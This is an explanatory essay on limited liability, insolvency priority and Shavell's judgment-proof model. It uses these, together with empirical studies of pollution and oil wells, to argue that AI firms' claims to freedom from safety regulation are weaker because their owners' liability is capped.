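# Limited liability, catastrophic risk and companies' claims to freedom from AI safety regulation

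## What limited liability is and who is left unpaid

Limited liability is the rule that the owners of a company can lose what they invested in it but do not owe its unpaid debts. Virtually every country has adopted some form of it, according to Carney's survey of the research, *Limited Liability* (1998). The rule lets people put savings into a business they do not run without risking their homes. It also means that when a company injures people and runs out of money, its owners do not have to compensate the victims themselves. Lawyers and economists have argued about this trade-off for decades, and the debate now extends to artificial intelligence. In *Against Limited Liability*, the law professor Lynn LoPucki (2026) lists AI, virus laboratories and cyber-warfare among the technologies that companies could use to cause ever-larger disasters while having almost no money to pay for the damage.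 The same worry is the starting point for an argument about regulation, which holds that a firm protected by limited liability has a weak claim to freedom from rules meant to prevent such disasters.

### A missing billion dollars

Suppose a company owns plant, patents and cash worth $3 billion and owes a bank $1 billion, so its net assets are $2 billion. A company is a legal person, so it owns the property, borrows the money and is sued in its own name. Its shareholders put in money in return for a claim on the profits and a vote on who runs the firm. An accident at the company then does $3 billion of damage to people who have never dealt with it. They sue in tort, the branch of law that lets injured people claim compensation for wrongs other than breach of contract, and they win. The company has no insurance for the accident.

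It now owes $4 billion and has $3 billion. It is insolvent, meaning that it cannot pay its debts in full, and a court-supervised procedure begins. In the United States, this is either Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, under which a trustee sells the company's assets and divides the proceeds, or Chapter 11, under which the company and its creditors (the people it owes) negotiate a plan that often keeps the business running. Either way, $1 billion of the debt goes unpaid. This is the excess harm, the part of the damage that the firm's own assets and insurance cannot cover.

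The shareholders lose their whole $2 billion stake. Limited liability means that nobody can make them pay more, however rich they are. The name is slightly misleading, because only the owners' liability is limited. The company is still liable for the full amount, and its creditors can take everything it has. Under some older regimes, including California's until 1931, the victims could have pursued the shareholders for the rest.

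So the loss falls on the creditors, and the order of payment determines which of them bear it. Justice Stephen Breyer summarised the American order in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp* (2017). Secured creditors come first. The company has pledged particular property to these lenders, as a homeowner pledges a house to a mortgage bank, and they collect from the sale of that property. Next come certain claims for wages and taxes, then the general unsecured creditors, and finally the shareholders, who get nothing until everyone above them has been paid in full. Tort victims are normally general unsecured creditors. Under the U.S. Code's *Distribution of property of the estate*, the section that governs liquidations, members of one class share a shortfall in proportion to what the company owes them. The same section ranks punitive damages, which courts award to punish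 rather than to compensate, below the general unsecured claims.

Applied to the example, leaving aside wages, taxes and the cost of the proceedings, different rankings give very different results:

| How the bank's $1 billion loan ranks | Bank recovers | Victims recover | Who bears the missing $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured on the company's property | $1 billion | $2 billion | Victims, all of it |
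| Unsecured, level with the victims | $0.75 billion | $2.25 billion | Victims $750 million, bank $250 million |
| Behind the victims | nothing | $3 billion | Bank, all of it |

The shareholders' position is the same in every row.

A company can also shrink the victims' share by borrowing against its property. Suppose the owners had financed the same $3 billion of property with $1 billion of their own money and $2 billion of secured loans. The lenders would be paid first, and the victims would collect $1 billion for $3 billion of damage. Buccola and Macey (2021) argue in *Claim Durability and Bankruptcy's Tort Problem* that Chapter 11 predictably places injured people behind financial lenders and so encourages firms to use too much secured debt.

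Victims also usually cannot recover profits that shareholders took out in good years. Verstein (2024), in *Incorporating Responsibility*, imagines a shareholder who puts $1 million into a company and draws $300,000 a year from it for twenty years. Then a poisoning comes to light, and the company owes the victim $500,000. If the company has less than that left, the victim is not paid in full, even though the shareholder has received $6 million.

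When a company does not pay for all the harm it causes, the injured bear the rest in lost earnings and untreated harm, or their insurers and the state bear it for them. Verstein points out that people can buy their own life, health and general liability insurance, and that an account of limited liability is too simple if it leaves this out. Such insurance does spare families from ruin, but the people at risk, rather than the business that endangers them, pay the premiums.

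Customers and neighbours of large firms also face such shortfalls. The Fire Victim Trust, which compensates people harmed by wildfires linked to the Californian utility PG&E, scheduled its final payment for 14 October 2026. That payment will bring victims' compensation to 71.25% of their approved claims. The American Bankruptcy Institute had earlier carried a report that the trust had just over $14 billion in assets and would probably face more than $19 billion in claims. Governments and insurance companies had settled with PG&E entirely for cash. The victims' percentage resulted from a negotiated plan, so it does not show what they would have received in a liquidation.

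### Why lenders come before victims

A secured bank collects before a passer-by whom the company harmed, even though the bank chose to deal with the company and the passer-by did not. *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency* (Casey and Gurrea-Martinez, 2026) sets out the usual justification, which has two parts. First, insolvency law generally respects the rights that creditors held before the insolvency, and a secured lender held a right to particular property. Second, lenders who can count on that right charge less and will lend to firms that could not otherwise borrow.

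Bebchuk and Fried (1996), in *The Uneasy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy*, argued that paying secured lenders in full before other creditors distorts the bargain between borrower and lender. The two can shift risk onto creditors who are in no position to respond, most clearly tort victims. Defenders of priority answer that cheap credit helps a firm stay solvent, which benefits everyone it might owe, and that compulsory insurance could protect victims without making loans more expensive. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez would keep priority for secured lenders as the default, but they are open to exceptions in industries where firms may injure people and are not required to carry insurance. Most countries treat victims as ordinary unsecured creditors, though Spain ranks them higher. American courts award injured people far larger sums than courts elsewhere, which has a similar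 effect to a higher rank because a larger claim receives a larger share of whatever money is available.

Paying victims before other creditors can only redistribute what the company has. In the example, doing so is enough to compensate the victims in full. If the accident had done $30 billion of damage, they would have received ten cents on the dollar instead of a little under seven.

### When owners do have to pay

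Limited liability does not protect shareholders who personally commit a tort. In exceptional cases, a court can also "pierce the corporate veil" and make owners pay a company's debts. Under the usual American test, according to Verstein, the owner must have dominated the company so thoroughly that it had no real separate existence, and respecting the separation must lead to injustice. Owners can guard against a finding of domination by keeping proper accounts, documenting meetings and making clear in what capacity they act. Claims against well-advised owners rarely succeed because these precautions are not hard to take.

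Courts seldom hold owners liable for a company's debts just because they put too little money into it for the risks it runs, which lawyers call undercapitalisation. LoPucki notes that no generally applicable American law requires a company to hold a minimum of capital or to buy liability insurance. If the law lets owners choose how much to stake, a court can hardly treat a small stake as an abuse in itself, so it looks for something more, such as owners mixing the company's money with their own. However, Carney reported that undercapitalisation alone may be enough in some jurisdictions, including several in Europe. Millon, in *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, calls the American doctrine incoherent and its results unpredictable, so owners there cannot be quite certain that they are safe from liability.

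American law students learn this point from the case of John Walkovszky, who was severely injured by a negligently driven New York taxi. The owners had divided a fleet of twenty cabs among ten companies and, as Verstein retells it, continually drained the income from each. The company that owned the cab was close to judgment-proof, meaning that its assets and insurance were too small to pay the damages a court might award. Walkovszky sued the main shareholder. In 1966 the state's highest court rejected the claim, observing that the law permits the incorporation of a business "for the very purpose of enabling its proprietors to ...".

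Large corporations can do the same thing with subsidiaries, which are companies they own. The parent is the shareholder, so limited liability protects it just as it protects a retired teacher with ten shares. If the $2 billion company in the example belonged to a parent worth $500 billion, the victims would still be $1 billion short unless they could pierce the veil or show that the parent had itself done wrong. LoPucki argues that even the largest businesses increasingly run their dangerous operations this way, taking out the profits as dividends while things go well.

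### Creditors who choose and creditors who do not

Suppose the bank in the example had lent without security and put the chance of the accident at 2% a year. An accident would lose it a quarter of its $1 billion loan, so its average loss from the risk would be $5 million a year. It could cover that by adding half a percentage point to the interest rate. The people living near the plant bear an average loss of $15 million a year (2% of $750 million), but nobody pays them for the risk, and they don't know they are creditors until the accident has happened.

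The debate over limited liability centres on the difference between creditors who agreed to deal with a firm and involuntary creditors, who did not. Hansmann and Kraakman's *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the best-known attack on the rule, would keep limited liability for debts that arise from contracts. Someone who lends or sells to a company can look at its net assets, judge how much risk its creditors bear and set terms to match. They can also refuse the deal or ask the owners to guarantee the debt personally, as owners of small firms often do. The parties can therefore bargain around limited liability. Involuntary creditors have no chance to bargain, so the owners alone decide how much of their property will be available to pay for harm they might cause.

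Most critics therefore accept limited liability for contract claims and attack it only for tort claims, though Halpern, Trebilcock and Turnbull proposed in 1980 to abolish it for both in small companies with few owners. Some contract creditors are also poorly placed to protect themselves. Employees and small suppliers have little power to set terms, and Casey and Gurrea-Martinez class them as only weakly able to adjust those terms to the risk of not being paid. Carney is more optimistic about suppliers, because they can watch each month whether a customer pays and can benefit from conditions that bigger lenders have negotiated.

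Voluntary creditors may even help victims. Carney reports the legal scholar Larry Ribstein's argument that unsecured lenders share the loss when a firm owes large damages, so they have a reason to charge reckless firms more or to insist on insurance. The table partly supports this argument. The unsecured bank loses $250 million and would want to be paid for that risk, but it has no reason to charge for the $750 million it will not lose. Once it takes security, its interest in the victims' claims largely disappears.

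Some claims fall between contract and tort because the injured people dealt with the firm but never knowingly took on the danger, such as a worker exposed to an undisclosed toxin or the buyer of a defective drug. Hansmann and Kraakman's test is whether such people could have assessed the risk and declined to deal before the injury. If they could, the claim counts as contractual and limited liability still protects the owners. A company that buys an AI coding tool after reading about its failures would probably have a contractual claim, but a patient whose hospital shuts down because somebody else misused the tool would not.

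### The argument in five premises

The argument about AI needs two more terms. Safety regulation means rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as licences, audits, reporting duties and powers to block a release. A liberty claim is a claim that a rule wrongs a person or firm by restricting its freedom of enterprise, research or expression. The argument then runs:

1. Limited liability caps what a firm's owners can lose, and where the firm's harm exceeds its means, the cap works at the victims' expense.
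2. The law grants this cap; owners did not get it by agreement with the people they might injure.
3. The cap makes firms take more risk than they would if their owners had to answer for all the harm.
4. AI developers could cause harm beyond what they are able to pay for.
5. Whoever keeps such protection cannot also claim full freedom from rules that aim to prevent the harm it would leave unpaid.

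Conclusion: AI firms' liberty claims against safety regulation are weaker than they would be if their owners had no such protection.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 are mainly empirical. They depend on how often victims are not fully compensated, how firms behave when their owners' losses are capped, and how large AI disasters could be relative to the money available to pay for them. Premise 1 is also partly conceptual, because "at the victims' expense" implies a comparison with another rule under which the owners would have paid. Premise 2 is mainly conceptual. Everyone agrees that statutes contain the rule, but they disagree about whether that makes it a special favour or just one of the ordinary ways the law defines who owes what to whom. Premise 5 is moral, and it is the only one that connects the facts about money to a conclusion about rights. Only premise 4 is specific to AI, so anyone who accepts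 the other four must draw the same conclusion about a chemical manufacturer or an oil shipper whose accidents could cause more damage than its assets would cover.

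## Why a firm that cannot pay for the full harm takes too little care

The standard reasoning behind premise 3, that a cap on owners' losses makes firms take more risk, comes from a short mathematical model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986). In the model, people who could cause more damage than they can pay for treat liability beyond their assets as if it did not exist. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage has no more reason to be careful than if the damage were $30,000. The result is the same whether they cannot pay because of limited liability, poverty, or a disaster large enough to bankrupt anyone.

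### Shavell's model

The model needs four quantities:

- x is the firm's yearly spending on care, such as inspections or testing.
- p(x) is the probability of an accident in that year. It falls as x rises, and each further dollar reduces it by less than the one before.
- L is the harm, in dollars, if the accident happens.
- A is the firm's assets, which are the most it can pay.

Society as a whole bears both the cost of care and the average harm from accidents. The best level of care is therefore the x that minimises

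x + p(x)L.

Now suppose that the firm faces strict liability, which means that it must pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was. If L is larger than A, the firm hands over A and the rest of the harm goes unpaid. The firm therefore chooses the x that minimises

x + p(x)min(L, A),

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, wrote the problem in this form, though with different letters.

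Another dollar of care is worth spending for society as long as it lowers the expected harm, p(x)L, by more than a dollar. The firm stops spending when another dollar no longer lowers its own expected loss, p(x)A, by that much. Because A is smaller than L, the firm gains only A/L of what society gains from any cut in the probability of an accident, so it stops sooner. Care therefore falls as assets fall, and a firm with almost no assets takes no care at all.

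Under the negligence rule, a firm owes damages only if it took less care than it should have. Shavell assumed that courts set the required standard at the level that is best for society. A firm that falls short of the standard puts all its assets at risk. Meeting the standard removes that risk, whereas the same care under strict liability only reduces it. As a result, some firms with assets below L will take proper care under negligence but not under strict liability. Firms with assets far below L will ignore the standard.

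### A firm with $10 billion

Take a firm with $10 billion of assets, no debt and no insurance. It has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster, and it can buy a precaution that halves this chance.

In the first case, the disaster would do $50 billion of harm, and the precaution costs $20 million a year. By halving the probability of the disaster, the precaution saves society 0.05% of $50 billion, or $25 million a year on average, so it is worth its price. But the firm can lose only $10 billion, so it will not take the precaution, which would save it only 0.05% of that amount, or $5 million a year on average.

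In the second case, the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm and the precaution costs $300 million. The precaution would save society $500 million a year, but it would still save the firm only $5 million.

| | Harm of $50 billion | Harm of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $20 million | $300 million |
| Yearly saving to society | $25 million | $500 million |
| Yearly saving to the firm under strict liability | $5 million | $5 million |
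| Assets a firm would need before it bought the precaution under strict liability | $40 billion | $600 billion |
| Assets it would need under negligence | $20 billion | $300 billion |

The last two rows show how much a negligence rule helps. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces the expected payment from 0.1% of the firm's assets to 0.05%, so in the first case it pays for itself once the firm has $40 billion in assets. Under negligence, it reduces the payment from 0.1% to nothing, so $20 billion is enough. The $10 billion firm would refuse the precaution under either rule.

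Negligence also works only if courts can tell which precautions a firm should have taken, which is difficult with a new technology. Whether it produces more care than strict liability is also open to dispute. Shavell treated care as effort that doesn't reduce the firm's assets, but a later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence if care costs money.

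The firm in the example would buy any precaution that halved the risk for less than $5 million, whether the disaster threatened ten thousand people or ten million. A larger possible harm justifies spending more on precautions, but the most the firm would spend stays the same. Simkovic (2018) makes the same point in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, using a nuclear operator that has $100 million. A disaster costing $120 million and one costing $120 billion are equally bad for its investors, so they could profit from skimping on maintenance even if this made an already ruinous accident far worse.

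Some precautions, such as lifeboats, reduce the harm an accident does but not its likelihood. *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) found that firms facing insolvency treat such measures as all or nothing. Suppose an emergency system could reduce the harm from $1 trillion to $100 billion. It would save society $900 million a year on average but save the firm nothing, since either disaster would take everything the firm has. A system that reduced the harm from $50 billion to $8 billion would leave the firm solvent after an accident, but would save it only $2 million a year, compared with $42 million for society. The incentive is therefore weakest for emergency plans, shutdown systems and other measures that matter only after an accident has begun.

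The firm may expect to pay even less than $10 billion. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a company with $3 billion that has caused $10 billion of damage. The victims might settle for $2.5 billion, because they could never collect more than $3 billion and a trial would bring costs, delay and the chance of losing. The company would then survive, despite having caused more than three times as much damage as it could pay for.

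### Too many hazardous firms, and firms of the wrong size

A firm that ignores part of the harm will also misjudge whether its business is worth running. In the $1 trillion case, the cheapest way to run the business safely costs society $800 million a year: $300 million for the precaution and $500 million for the average harm that remains. The business should exist only if its benefits exceed this. But its owners will run it without the precaution as long as it earns more than $10 million a year, which is 0.1% of what they can lose. So hazardous industries attract too much investment. However, profits can understate what a business is worth to society, because customers and imitators may gain as well, so a firm that could not cover its full accident costs out of profits might still do more good than harm.

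Negligence rules are better at making firms take care than at limiting how much dangerous work they do. A firm that has met the legal standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may take on too much dangerous work even if it could pay for all of them.

Limited liability can make a firm either too small or too large. When a small taxi company buys another cab, it also adds to the property that victims of its existing cabs could seize. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that this usually keeps such companies too small, which fits the New York fleet whose owners put two cabs in each company. A firm can grow too large when it risks a rare catastrophe that would cost far more than the firm is worth, as in the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. If the probability of disaster rises faster than output, growth adds mostly to losses that the firm will never pay.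 A business that can cheaply divide itself into subsidiaries has no reason to stay small, because it can put each new operation in a separate subsidiary with few assets.

Software makes it easy for a firm with few assets to do widespread damage. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups that sell automated legal help to thousands of users at little cost. One systematic error could harm many users at once, and the start-up's assets might not cover even a small part of their losses. These users are customers rather than strangers, but the firm has the same incentive to take too little care.

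### Borrowing and closing down

Owners can also reduce the amount they have at stake through secured borrowing, which leaves less for victims and weakens the incentive to be careful. If the owners of the $10 billion firm replaced $6 billion of their own money with secured loans, an accident would cost them only $4 billion, and halving its probability would be worth $2 million a year to them instead of $5 million.

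Owners can also close the firm before anyone sues. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that American state law generally lets creditors pursue shareholders for what they received in a liquidation, but commonly for only three to five years. If a chemical causes cancer after twenty years, its maker has time to sell the plant, distribute the proceeds and dissolve. Some courts make a company that buys and continues the product line liable for the seller's past wrongs, which lowers the price a buyer will pay. Owners can avoid that discount by selling the machines, land and patents separately.

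Simkovic adds that a company run purely for its shareholders might seek risks that would all cause losses at the same time. Once one loss has made the company insolvent, further losses in the same event cost the shareholders nothing. Three losses in the same crisis therefore cost them less than three in different years.

### Why such a firm buys little or no insurance

A firm that cannot pay for the whole harm has little reason to buy liability insurance, even though insurance would provide money for victims and make the firm pay a premium in line with the danger.

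Insurance priced at the average loss would cost $50 million a year for a $50 billion disaster with a 0.1% yearly chance. Without insurance, the firm's own average loss is $10 million a year, so the other $40 million of the premium would protect people whom the firm would otherwise leave uncompensated. Full cover for the $1 trillion disaster would cost $1 billion a year, of which $990 million would protect others.

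Partial cover is no more attractive. The firm could insure itself for $5 billion at a premium of $5 million a year. But after a $50 billion accident, the victims would take the insurer's $5 billion and all of the firm's assets, so the firm would have paid the premium without protecting any of those assets.

Shavell proved that an injurer that cares only about average gains and losses will buy no insurance when the possible harm exceeds its assets. An injurer that dislikes risk may buy insurance, even though part of the premium covers losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. If the insurer can observe how careful the injurer is, the injurer buys no cover when its assets are below a critical level, which is less than the possible harm, and full cover when they are above it. If the insurer cannot observe care, the critical level is higher and the injurer buys only partial cover above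 it.

The model is consistent with the fact that businesses buy liability insurance. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that where accidents vary widely in size, a firm has reason to insure against the smaller ones, which it would have to pay for itself, and to limit its cover to well below the harm from the largest. An underwriter at Aetna told them in 1990 that roughly a third of its ordinary business policies had a limit of about $300,000 per accident, a third about $500,000 and a third about $1 million. A firm can therefore have almost no cover for a catastrophe even if it is well insured against accidents such as someone slipping on its stairs.

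A legal duty to insure would make the firm pay for more of the risk it creates. However, Shavell found that this duty could make the firm less careful if the insurer could not observe the firm's precautions, because the insurer's money would be at risk instead of the firm's.

### How much of this limited liability causes

A is what the injurer can pay, and the formulas have no separate term for shareholders. A firm's A is small partly because limited liability stops victims from collecting from its shareholders. To say that limited liability causes carelessness, one has to ask what A would have been without it.

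A worked example in Simkovic separates the two causes. An investor with $900 million considers a venture that has a 90% chance of earning $500 million and a 10% chance of losing $4.5 billion. Counting every loss, the venture is worth nothing on average, because the expected gain and the expected loss are both $450 million. If the investor owns the venture directly, they can lose at most $900 million, so the expected loss is $90 million and the venture is worth $360 million to them. If they put $100 million into a company that runs the venture, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the venture is worth $440 million to them.

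Of that $440 million, $360 million comes from the investor's inability to pay and $80 million from limited liability. The split depends entirely on the investor's wealth. An investor with $4.5 billion would gain nothing on average by owning the venture directly, so limited liability would account for the full $440 million.

The same reasoning divides possible harms into three ranges:

| Size of the harm | Who could pay for all of it | How much of the shortfall limited liability causes |
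|---|---|---|
| Within the firm's own means | The firm | There is no shortfall |
| Beyond the firm's means but within its owners' | The firm and its owners together | All of it |
| Beyond the means of the firm and its owners together | Nobody who is liable | Only the part that the owners could have paid |

An $8 billion accident at the $10 billion firm belongs in the top row. A $50 billion accident belongs in the middle row if the owners have another $40 billion between them. In that case, limited liability is why victims go unpaid and why the firm has too little incentive to buy the $20 million precaution. Owners who had to pay the full $50 billion would buy it. A $1 trillion disaster would cost a hundred times what the firm is worth, and its owners probably could not raise the rest even if they were legally required to. Making them liable would still encourage more care by putting more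 money at risk. But under any liability rule, part of the loss would be uncompensable harm, meaning harm that nobody liable could pay for or that money cannot repair.

The difference matters for premise 3. As the possible harm grows beyond what the owners could pay, the firm's incentive to be careful shrinks relative to the danger, but limited liability explains less of the shortfall. An argument against limited liability that cites the worst imaginable AI disasters therefore relies on the cases where the rule makes the smallest relative difference.

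Suppose a programmer with no savings, who has never formed a company, releases a tool that strangers use to shut down hospitals. The programmer has no limited liability and is liable for all the harm, but cannot pay for any of it. Shavell's model predicts that this person will take less care than the $10 billion firm. Owners with modest savings are in a similar position even under unlimited liability, because they can declare personal bankruptcy. An argument based on inability to pay therefore applies to the programmer's claim to be free of safety regulation as much as to any company's, but an argument based on owners' legal protection does not apply to the programmer at all. The argument in five premises relies on that legal protection, so the judgment-proof problem does not automatically give it full support.

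Nobody would be left to sue a firm that caused human extinction, so its expected payment is zero whether it has $10 or $10 trillion, and whether or not its owners have limited liability. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest distinguish being unable to pay from never facing a lawsuit. A firm with too little money avoids paying only for the harm beyond its assets, while a chance of escaping a lawsuit lowers the expected payment for every accident, large or small. Courts can correct for this chance by raising damages. If victims sue in half of all cases, doubling the award restores the incentive to take care, but no increase is large enough when the chance of a lawsuit is zero.

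The people running the firm would also die in an extinction, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But they stand to lose only their own lives and those of people they care about, out of some eight billion. The risk of extinction is therefore an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity and profit from it. Abolishing limited liability would not remove this externality. Limited liability matters more for the smaller accidents that similar carelessness could cause, because survivors could sue.

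### What makes firms more careful than the model predicts

Shavell's result is about incentives from liability. Firms have other reasons to avoid disasters, some of which come from the prospect of insolvency itself. In *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?*, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006) point out that victims cannot collect money a firm has already spent on safety, which makes precautions cheaper for a firm that may go bankrupt. The effect is tiny when accidents are rare. In the $50 billion case, it would reduce the real cost of the $20 million precaution by about $10,000. The same researchers found that a shipping firm without lifeboats, which would lose everything in a shipwreck, may spend more than it should on navigation.

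Fear of ruin is a stronger reason to take care. Owners who have most of their wealth in one business may give up a good deal of profit to avoid even a small chance of losing that wealth. Most shareholders of large companies are not in that position. Simkovic describes an investor with small stakes in thousands of nuclear plants, each a separate company with an independent risk of an accident. Even if risk-averse, this investor would do best if every plant skimped on maintenance, because the savings would add up across the portfolio and each accident would cost only one small stake. This reasoning is less convincing for a $1 trillion disaster, which would damage many of the other businesses in the portfolio.

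Managers cannot spread their careers across thousands of companies as shareholders can spread their investments, so they may fear bankruptcy more. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that this fear could make managers too cautious about some projects, but doubt that it does much to prevent harms that appear ten or twenty years later, when those managers have left. A bankrupt company can also stay in business and keep its executives. Boards often use share-based pay to make managers more willing to take the risks that shareholders prefer.

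In the example, managers would find the $20 million precaution worthwhile only if they feared bankruptcy as much as a $40 billion loss, four times what the firm owns. That is conceivable for people whose jobs and reputations depend on the firm. For the $300 million precaution, they would have to fear it as much as a $600 billion loss. The company can go bankrupt only once, so this fear, like the shareholders' possible loss, does not grow with the harm to outsiders.

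Shareholders stand to lose the market value of their shares, which may be far more than the firm's plant and cash would fetch at auction. A firm with $10 billion of equipment and a market value of $100 billion has ten times as much reason to be careful as its equipment alone would suggest. On these figures, its owners would buy the $20 million precaution but still refuse the one that costs $300 million.

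Reputation protects some victims better than others. Shavell notes that customers who know a product is dangerous will pay less for it, so the maker has a reason to improve safety even if it could never pay their damages. Involuntary creditors have no such influence. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) applies this distinction to frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time, and concludes that market pressure is too weak to prevent catastrophes that hit outsiders. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and argues for a carefully designed insurance mandate, so the conclusion suits the employer's business, but it follows from the same logic as Shavell's. Trout adds that after an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American reactor accident, every developer would lose public trust, including the careful ones, so no single company has enough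 reason to pay for preventing such an accident.

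## Evidence on how limited liability affects the harm firms do

Fear of bankruptcy or a ruined reputation might keep firms careful even when they could never pay for the harm they risk. This is hard to test because almost every modern company has had limited liability since its founding, so there are few companies without it to compare. The best evidence comes from the rare occasions when a court or legislature suddenly changed who would have to pay.

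### A ruling that protected parent companies

Under the American Superfund law of 1980, the government can make the owners and "operators" of a contaminated site pay to clean it up. Courts long disagreed about when a parent company counted as an operator of its subsidiary's plant. In some regions, a parent was liable if it had the power to control the subsidiary or took part in its daily business, while in others it was liable only if a court pierced the corporate veil. The Supreme Court settled the disagreement in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), ruling that a parent must pay only if a court pierces the veil or if the parent itself ran the polluting facility. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget are not enough to make the parent liable.

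The ruling gave parents new protection in regions that held about half of the plants, and changed little elsewhere. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses this difference as a natural experiment. It compares how many pounds of toxic chemicals plants in the two groups of regions put into the ground, for example in landfills, allowing for differences between parents and between chemicals. The data run from 1994 to 2003 and cover 6,953 parent companies, with an average of just under three plants each. A recession or a new national policy would have affected both groups, so the comparison largely cancels out such causes.

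Over the next five years, ground emissions at plants in the newly protected regions rose by 5–9% relative to the others. These plants also made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their equipment and processes. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the plants were emitting more to produce about the same amount.

Most of the increase in emissions came from subsidiaries that were closer to insolvency. Limited liability benefits a parent only when its subsidiary can't pay its own debts, so if emissions had risen just as much at healthy subsidiaries, the cause would probably have been something else. The increase was also larger where executives' pay rewarded risk-taking. Shares in the most exposed parents gained about 1% around the time of the oral arguments, which suggests that investors saw the value of the protection.

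The companies report their own emissions, although the government audits the reports and can punish false ones. Pounds of chemicals are only a rough guide to harm. The 5–9% increase happened even though another federal law already regulated waste at working plants.

The main limit of Akey and Appel's evidence is that the ruling concerned parent companies, which can order a subsidiary to install new equipment, while small shareholders cannot. The rule that the Supreme Court rejected was close to what lawyers call controller liability, under which those who control a firm have unlimited liability and passive investors remain protected. The results are good evidence that removing such liability makes firms pollute more, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if small shareholders had to pay.

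### Texas oil producers that had to insure

An oil well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater unless it is sealed with cement at the end of its life. A producer with few assets can avoid paying for this by pumping the well until it is nearly dry and then going bankrupt. In 2001, Texas passed a law that made this harder. According to the American Economic Association's summary, producers had to buy private insurance for environmental damage exceeding their own assets, and insurers set the premiums based on each producer's finances and safety record.

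The requirement took effect over twelve months from March 2002, as each producer's annual licence came up for renewal. The state regulator assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when to comply. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could therefore compare producers that already had to insure with similar producers that did not yet have to. The figures below come from the paper's online appendix. An orphan well is one that its owner has abandoned without sealing.

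| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry | 14.9% in the year the rule took effect, 9.2% the year before |
| Exit among the smallest fifth of producers | 28.3%, up from 16.5% |
| Exit among the largest fifth | 7.1%, almost unchanged from 7.0% |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of producers | Fell by about 5% |
| Orphan wells per lease left by departing producers | Fell by 65% |
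| Violations of water-protection rules | Fell by 22–24% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active drilling rig | Fell by 69% |

Larger producers with better environmental records took over most of the output that small ones gave up. About 16% of leases held by the smallest 60% of producers changed hands during the year, compared with 9% in the surrounding years. The production that stopped altogether was expensive, and Boomhower suggests it may have been worth less than the damage it caused. This fits the prediction that hazardous industries attract too many firms when owners can avoid paying for part of the harm.

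The evidence on exit and output is stronger than the environmental evidence, which mostly comes from comparing the years before and after the law. A safer technology introduced at the same time could have caused a similar drop. Boomhower therefore compared Texas with Louisiana, which had not changed its rules, and still found a 51% fall in blowouts. The estimated fall in water violations is barely statistically significant.

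The Texas law left owners' limited liability in place and made insurers back their firms. A fifth of these firms also had annual revenue below about $27,000, so their owners might have been unable to pay for a serious spill even without limited liability. The Texas results are therefore strong evidence that inability to pay makes firms do more damage, but they do not show how much of that inability came from limited liability.

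### Moving the danger to smaller firms

If small firms can escape liability more easily, large firms have a reason to leave dangerous work to them. The economists Ringleb and Wiggins examined this possibility in an influential 1990 study, *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, the study found that small firms formed in hazardous industries at an unusually high rate between 1967 and 1980, compared with overall industrial trends. Ringleb and Wiggins attributed much of this to a desire to avoid claims from workers, customers and people harmed by pollution.

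They concluded that lawsuits may be a poor way to control industrial hazards, since firms can reorganise to avoid them. Hansmann and Kraakman thought it at least as natural to conclude that limited liability should be reconsidered. If the owners of the new small firms had to pay, setting up those firms would do much less to avoid liability.

Neither conclusion follows from the number of firms alone. The study did not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones and how many were independent, and the two cases need different remedies. A count of firms also does not measure accidents. Companies had limited liability throughout the period, so the study could not compare the industry with and without it. Small firms might have multiplied for other reasons, such as large manufacturers finding it cheaper to hire specialists.

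Companies sometimes said openly that they were trying to limit their liability. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a report that the tobacco company Philip Morris created its holding company partly to protect each business from the liabilities of the others. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors transport its crude oil, which would protect it from liability for spills.

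Recent work on oil and gas gives clearer evidence because it follows individual wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that wells earning little revenue are especially likely to pass to firms that also earn little. These wells then produce about as much as similar wells that did not change owners, but their new owners are less likely to seal them. The data come from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania (Ford School of Public Policy, *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*, 2026).

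Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Suppose a well has $50,000 of profit left in it and will cost $100,000 to seal. It is worth minus $50,000 to a company that expects to pay for the sealing and up to $50,000 to one that expects to be bankrupt by then, so both can gain if the first sells it to the second. Some sales have a more innocent explanation, since a small operator may run an old well more cheaply. Lower running costs would not by themselves explain why the new owners seal fewer wells, though they might explain why some wells stay open longer.

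Texas still has orphan wells despite its insurance rule. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, reports that the cost of sealing and cleaning them up has reached a record $202 million, because the wells are more numerous and deeper and the work has become more expensive.

### What limited liability does for investment

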